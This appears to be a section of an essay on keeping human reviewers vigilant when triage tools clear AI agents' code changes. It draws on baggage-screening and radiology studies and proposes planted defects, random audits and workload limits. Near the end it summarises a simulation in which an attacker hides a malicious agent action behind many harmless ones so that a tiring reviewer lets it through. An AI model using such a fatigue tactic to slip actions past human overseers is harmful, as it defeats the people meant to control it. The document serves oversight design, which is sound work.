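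There is good evidence for marking only danger when it comes to the marked items. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. However, those experiments put warnings on a high proportion of the false posts, so they are weaker evidence about a tool that misses most of the harm. Leaving the other changes unmarked may have one advantage over labeling them "safe", because a reviewer can't later point to a recorded clearance. Radiologists seemed slightly more willing to follow a verdict when it stayed on file. No one has tested whether reviewers would read an unmarked change more carefully than one marked "probably safe".

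The third option is to state exactly what the tool checked. For example, "No secrets found" means that a scan of the code found no passwords or access keys. The team can measure how often that label is wrong much more easily than it can for "safe", and the reviewer still has to think about everything else.

People may read too much into precise statements too. The "AI-Generated" label and Chrome's statement about the connection were both precise. The programmers who worked with a coding agent had read that its checks covered only basic functionality, yet most silent defects got through. But those programmers couldn't see exactly what the checks covered, and the other two studies weren't about experts. A professional programmer presumably knows that a scan for passwords doesn't test permissions, but may not think of it while looking at a row of green ticks.

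The label could therefore also name an important risk that the tool did not check. On the invented shop's new page, it might read "No secrets found. Access to other customers' orders not checked." The colleague would then have a specific question to answer before approving the page. Reviewers would probably stop noticing this warning if it appeared on every change, so the tool would have to show it only where customer data was involved. The tool would also have to detect that permissions matter on this page, which it might fail to do if it had overlooked the missing check.

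Of the three, warnings combined with a short statement of what the tool did and didn't check seem the most promising, mainly because they avoid an overall claim of safety that the tool can't support. Researchers could test this by giving four groups of reviewers the same changes, all wrongly cleared by the tool. One group would see "probably safe", one no mark, one the specific statement, and one would work without any triage. The last group is essential because reviewers who see no mark would still know that the tool had checked the changes.

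## Planted defects, audits and limits on workload

People miss rare things more often than common ones, with or without a label, and harmful changes are just as rare when the label is hidden or reworded. A team therefore also needs ways to keep its reviewers searching and to check whether they still are.

### Missing what one seldom finds

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the problem in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

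People seem to miss rare types of target even when other types are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who finds ordinary bugs every day may therefore still be bad at spotting a rarer defect, such as a missing permission check.

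Experts at work also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Fourteen radiologists read them under invented patient names and missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Between them, the six found all 15 cancers that the hospital readings had missed.

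The two settings differed in more than rarity, since no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory readings. But Evans and colleagues point out that this difference should have made the radiologists more careful in the hospital.

Triage makes harmful changes more common in the flagged pile and rarer in the cleared one. In the invented example, one in seven flagged changes is harmful, compared with one in 220 cleared changes. Even if reviewers ignored the label, they might search the cleared pile less well because they almost never find anything there.

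### What makes people search better

Psychologists have had trouble reducing the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that did not remove it: making people wait before answering, splitting each image in two, and using an eye tracker to show people which parts they had not looked at. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention, which may be why extra time does so little.

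Showing people more targets works better. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. Ten blocks of 40 extra bags interrupted the search. Half of these extra bags contained a target, and people received feedback on each answer. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that people then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, though they also raised more false alarms.

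Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one image in ten contained a T. Mixing 50 images with a known T into 250 ordinary ones, and giving feedback after each of the 50, raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary images, with almost no false alarms.

In the second experiment, students had to look for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students, with one letter planted four times as often as the other. Students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets when there were also planted ones, and 68.0% when there weren't. With plants, they looked first at items that resembled the letter planted more often but didn't inspect more items overall,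 so the plants seem to have changed where they searched rather than how thoroughly.

Chen and Howe tested whether one searcher who received many planted targets could do better than two searchers without them, for about the same work. Their more realistic experiment used blurred discs to represent tumours. The arrangement with planted targets produced more hits but also more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that the searchers had become better at telling tumours from harmless spots. With only seven pairs of searchers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. A software team might still welcome more hits even with more false alarms, because a needless objection usually wastes only a few minutes, while a missed security hole can do far more harm.

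### Fictional weapons in passengers' bags

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP) software every day to add a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software added the item. If it did, the software removes the image and the screener examines the real bag again. If not, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the missed image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

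The results have consequences. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening again, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

There is good evidence that TIP scores reflect screeners' ability to detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared 728 screeners' hit rates on 1.2 million projected images, collected over four years at one European airport, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. A TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners detected a larger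 share of the projected items than of the real ones, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would catch 90% of real weapons.

The test also has to be hard enough to separate good screeners from poor ones. Hofer and Schwaninger found that scores on cabin bags were too unreliable for judging individuals, probably because nearly everyone scored near the top. Harder images of checked luggage worked much better. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they learned to recognize the pictures.

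Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners judge 600 projected images, and the ratings suggest that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Because these flaws can reveal that an image is artificial, screeners could learn to look for them instead of the weapons.

None of these airport studies included screeners who worked without planted images, so they don't show that planting helps screeners catch more real weapons. The evidence for an improvement comes from laboratory searches like Becker's first experiment, in which one image in six was planted, a much higher rate than the one in about 35 at Buser's airport.

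An organisation also has to use the data. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2016 that between 2009 and 2014 some American airports had not reported screeners' test results as required, and that officials did not systematically analyse the results for national trends.

### Planting a defect in an agent's change

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose the same method for people who oversee agents. They call the planted errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They don't report a trial. A software team could model one on the airport and hospital studies.

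Suppose an agent submits a page that shows the invented shop's customers their deliveries. The page is sound, and the triage clears it. The team then makes a private copy, removes the permission check and runs the triage on the copy. If the triage flags the copy, the team discards it, because the aim is to learn what reviewers do with wrongly cleared changes. If the triage clears it, a reviewer receives the copy with the usual label, test results and description.

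A planted defect is working code that could be merged and do harm, unlike the gun images projected onto X-rays in baggage screening. The merge system must therefore block every planted defect, even if someone approves it, and the faulty copy of the code must never run where it can reach real customers' data. The list of planted defects must be kept where neither reviewers nor agents can read it. Otherwise an agent might build further work on the faulty copy or reveal the defect in a comment.

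Once the reviewer has decided, the tool reveals the planted defect, points out the missing check and restores the original change, which still needs a proper review. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no projected item. A reviewer could approve the original change without checking it properly for a similar reason.

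A catch should count only if the reviewer names the planted fault. The team also needs to record how often reviewers object to correct changes, since someone who objects to everything will never miss a planted fault. The best way to create new faults is probably to take harmful changes that the triage cleared in the past and adapt them to different code.

### How many plants a team needs

If reviewers catch all of n planted defects, their true miss rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound on that rate, m, is the value at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

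(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 60 plants, m is 4.9%. A handy approximation is 3/n, which gives 5%.

A team should be suspicious if its reviewers catch all 60 plants. Reviewers who catch 60% of harmful changes, as in the invented example, would catch 60 equally difficult plants in a row less than once in a trillion attempts. Either the reviewers are far better than that or the plants are too easy. If reviewers caught 36 of the 60, their estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 47% to 72%.

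Detecting a decline takes more plants. Let p₁ be the catch rate in one period, p₂ the rate in a later one and p̄ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of plants needed in each period is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Fall in catch rate | Plants needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 60% to 30% | 42 |
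| From 60% to 40% | 97 |
| From 60% to 50% | 388 |

If one change in 50 is a plant, a team has to review 4,850 changes to see 97 plants. A single reviewer with 13 pull requests a week, the typical load at Vercel before it began approving changes automatically, would need about seven years. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied saw an average of 345 projected images every six months, and the researchers recommend about 100 even for a rough comparison between people. A software team can therefore use planted defects to measure its performance as a group, but rarely the performance of one member. The formula also assumes that plants are independent. If a few reviewers see most of the plants, or most plants contain the same fault, the team needs more plants.

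The same numbers apply to a test that hides the verdict on a random half of a team's changes. With 97 defects planted in each half, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the label cut the catch rate from 60% to 40%. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could finish such a test in a month or two if it planted defects at the airport's rate.

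### Objections to planting

Planted defects may make reviewers alert only to the kind of fault that is planted. Becker's students got no better at finding the letter that was never planted, and a reviewer who has seen ten missing permission checks may be no better at spotting a malicious package. A team can vary the faults, but it can't plant a kind nobody has thought of. It could plant one or two familiar kinds only occasionally, to see whether any extra vigilance carries over to them.

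Planted defects can also change the catch rate they are meant to measure. In the invented example, if one in 50 cleared changes is a plant, reviewers of the cleared pile encounter faults about five times as often as before. They may then search harder, which would make the measured catch rate higher than the rate without plants. Evans and colleagues added cases so slowly that cancers made up only about 1% of the scans, compared with 0.3% normally. A team should plant defects rarely to measure the catch rate accurately, but it probably has to plant them often to keep reviewers alert.

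Reading the plants takes a modest amount of time by comparison: 194 plants at five minutes each is about 16 hours, spread over the whole team. Making the plants and checking that they work as intended also takes time, and could easily take longer than reading them.

Reviewers may resent being tested by their employer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for it. Reviewers with a target to meet might look for signs that a defect was planted, as some screeners may do with projected weapons. A team can reduce the resentment by telling everyone that some defects are planted and publishing only group results. Little is lost by leaving out individual results, which would usually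 be too uncertain to judge anyone fairly.

### Random audits

An audit can find faults that nobody thought to plant. The team picks a fixed share of cleared changes at random, and a second reviewer examines each one in full without seeing the label or the first reviewer's decision. Auditing before the merge also prevents the harm that any faults it finds would have caused.

Random selection matters because any rule based on risk would leave the safest-looking changes unread, and an attacker would disguise attacks as those. If the team audits 5% of cleared changes, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 disguised attacks gets a full review, though the auditor still has to recognise the attack.

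Estimating how many harmful changes the triage clears takes many hours of auditing. If one in 220 cleared changes is harmful, a team must examine about 660 to have a 95% chance of including one, which takes 330 hours at half an hour each. If a hundred audits find nothing, the team can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of cleared changes contain harm the auditor could recognise. A sample of that size can reveal that a triage tool has broken down after an update, but not that it has become slightly worse.

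An audit estimates how many harmful changes the triage lets through. Planted defects let a team estimate how many of those changes the reviewers would catch. The team needs both numbers to know how much harm reaches its users.

The first reviewers could also become more careful if they know that someone may check their work. Accountability made students more careful, but it is unclear whether it did the same for pilots.

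### Rotation and long runs of approvals

Airports limit how long screeners look at X-ray images. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU allows screeners 20 minutes at a time, and that little is known about how performance changes during a session. Screeners at the airport Buser studied rotated among four positions.

Rotation is harder to copy in software, because a reviewer who moves to unfamiliar code loses the knowledge needed to notice a missing permission check. A team could instead rotate people between flagged and cleared changes in code they know. Harm is much more common in flagged changes, so a period of reviewing them would resemble the bursts of frequent targets that helped in Wolfe's experiment. The benefit might be brief once reviewers return to cleared changes, since Chen and Howe note that the effect of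 a burst wears off over a few dozen images.

Approval rates rise as reviewers gain experience with agents, and some researchers recommend checking anyone who approves a long run of changes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other warning signs, such as shorter reviews with the same approval rate, or fewer requests for information when the stakes go up.

A long run of approvals on cleared changes says very little about whether a reviewer is reading them. A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful changes, and objects to nothing else, has a 58% chance of approving 200 cleared changes in a row, and someone who approves everything unread would produce the same record. A long run is therefore a good reason to test a reviewer, but a poor reason to reprimand one. Missing one planted defect wouldn't show that a reviewer had stopped reading either, since the reviewer who catches 60% would miss it 40% of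 the time. That reviewer would miss three in a row only about 6% of the time.

If reviewers know that a run of approvals triggers an audit, they can avoid one by raising a trivial objection. Starting audits at random prevents this.

### When more review lowers safety

These checks add work, and a tired reviewer may catch less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) models this effect for people who approve individual actions by a coding agent. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The paper combines real measurements of the software with a simulation of the person.

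For the measurements, Turan labelled 125 actions by hand as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked, deliberately including many ambiguous or disguised ones. The risk scores, most of them from a small Claude model, separated these actions poorly. To catch every dangerous action, the software had to send practically every safe one to a person too. Three simulated reviewers, which were language models with different instructions, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

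The reviewer is simulated rather than human. It makes no mistakes for the first C actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every danger among the first 25 actions and only one in five from the 65th onwards.

| Actions before fatigue (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
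|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer is worse than sending about two thirds of them. Some of the extra actions are dangerous, but reading them all makes the reviewer less reliable on everything that follows. In another simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends only 26%, the attacker needs more than 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

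Turan says the main result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so the model can't show the effect of breaks. In Yan's experiment, real people each made at most 18 decisions, too few to test for this kind of fatigue.

Extra work can cause reviewers to miss more harmful changes even if they don't get tired, because they may not have time to read everything carefully. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 100 changes carefully, catches 80% of the harmful ones among them and approves everything else unread. Given only the 114 flagged changes from the invented example, the reviewer catches about 11 harmful ones. Given all 1,000 in random order with no labels, the reviewer catches between one and two on average. This is a strong argument for sorting the work, but that can be done without calling the remaining changes safe.

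A team could replace the assumed curve with a measured one by planting defects at random times of day and comparing the catch rate early and late in people's review sessions. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 40% after the twentieth change, the team would have grounds for a limit of about 20 changes per session. It would also need a rule for changes above the limit, which could wait or go to another reviewer. If those changes were merged unread because the triage had cleared them, a label meant to be advisory would be replacing review.
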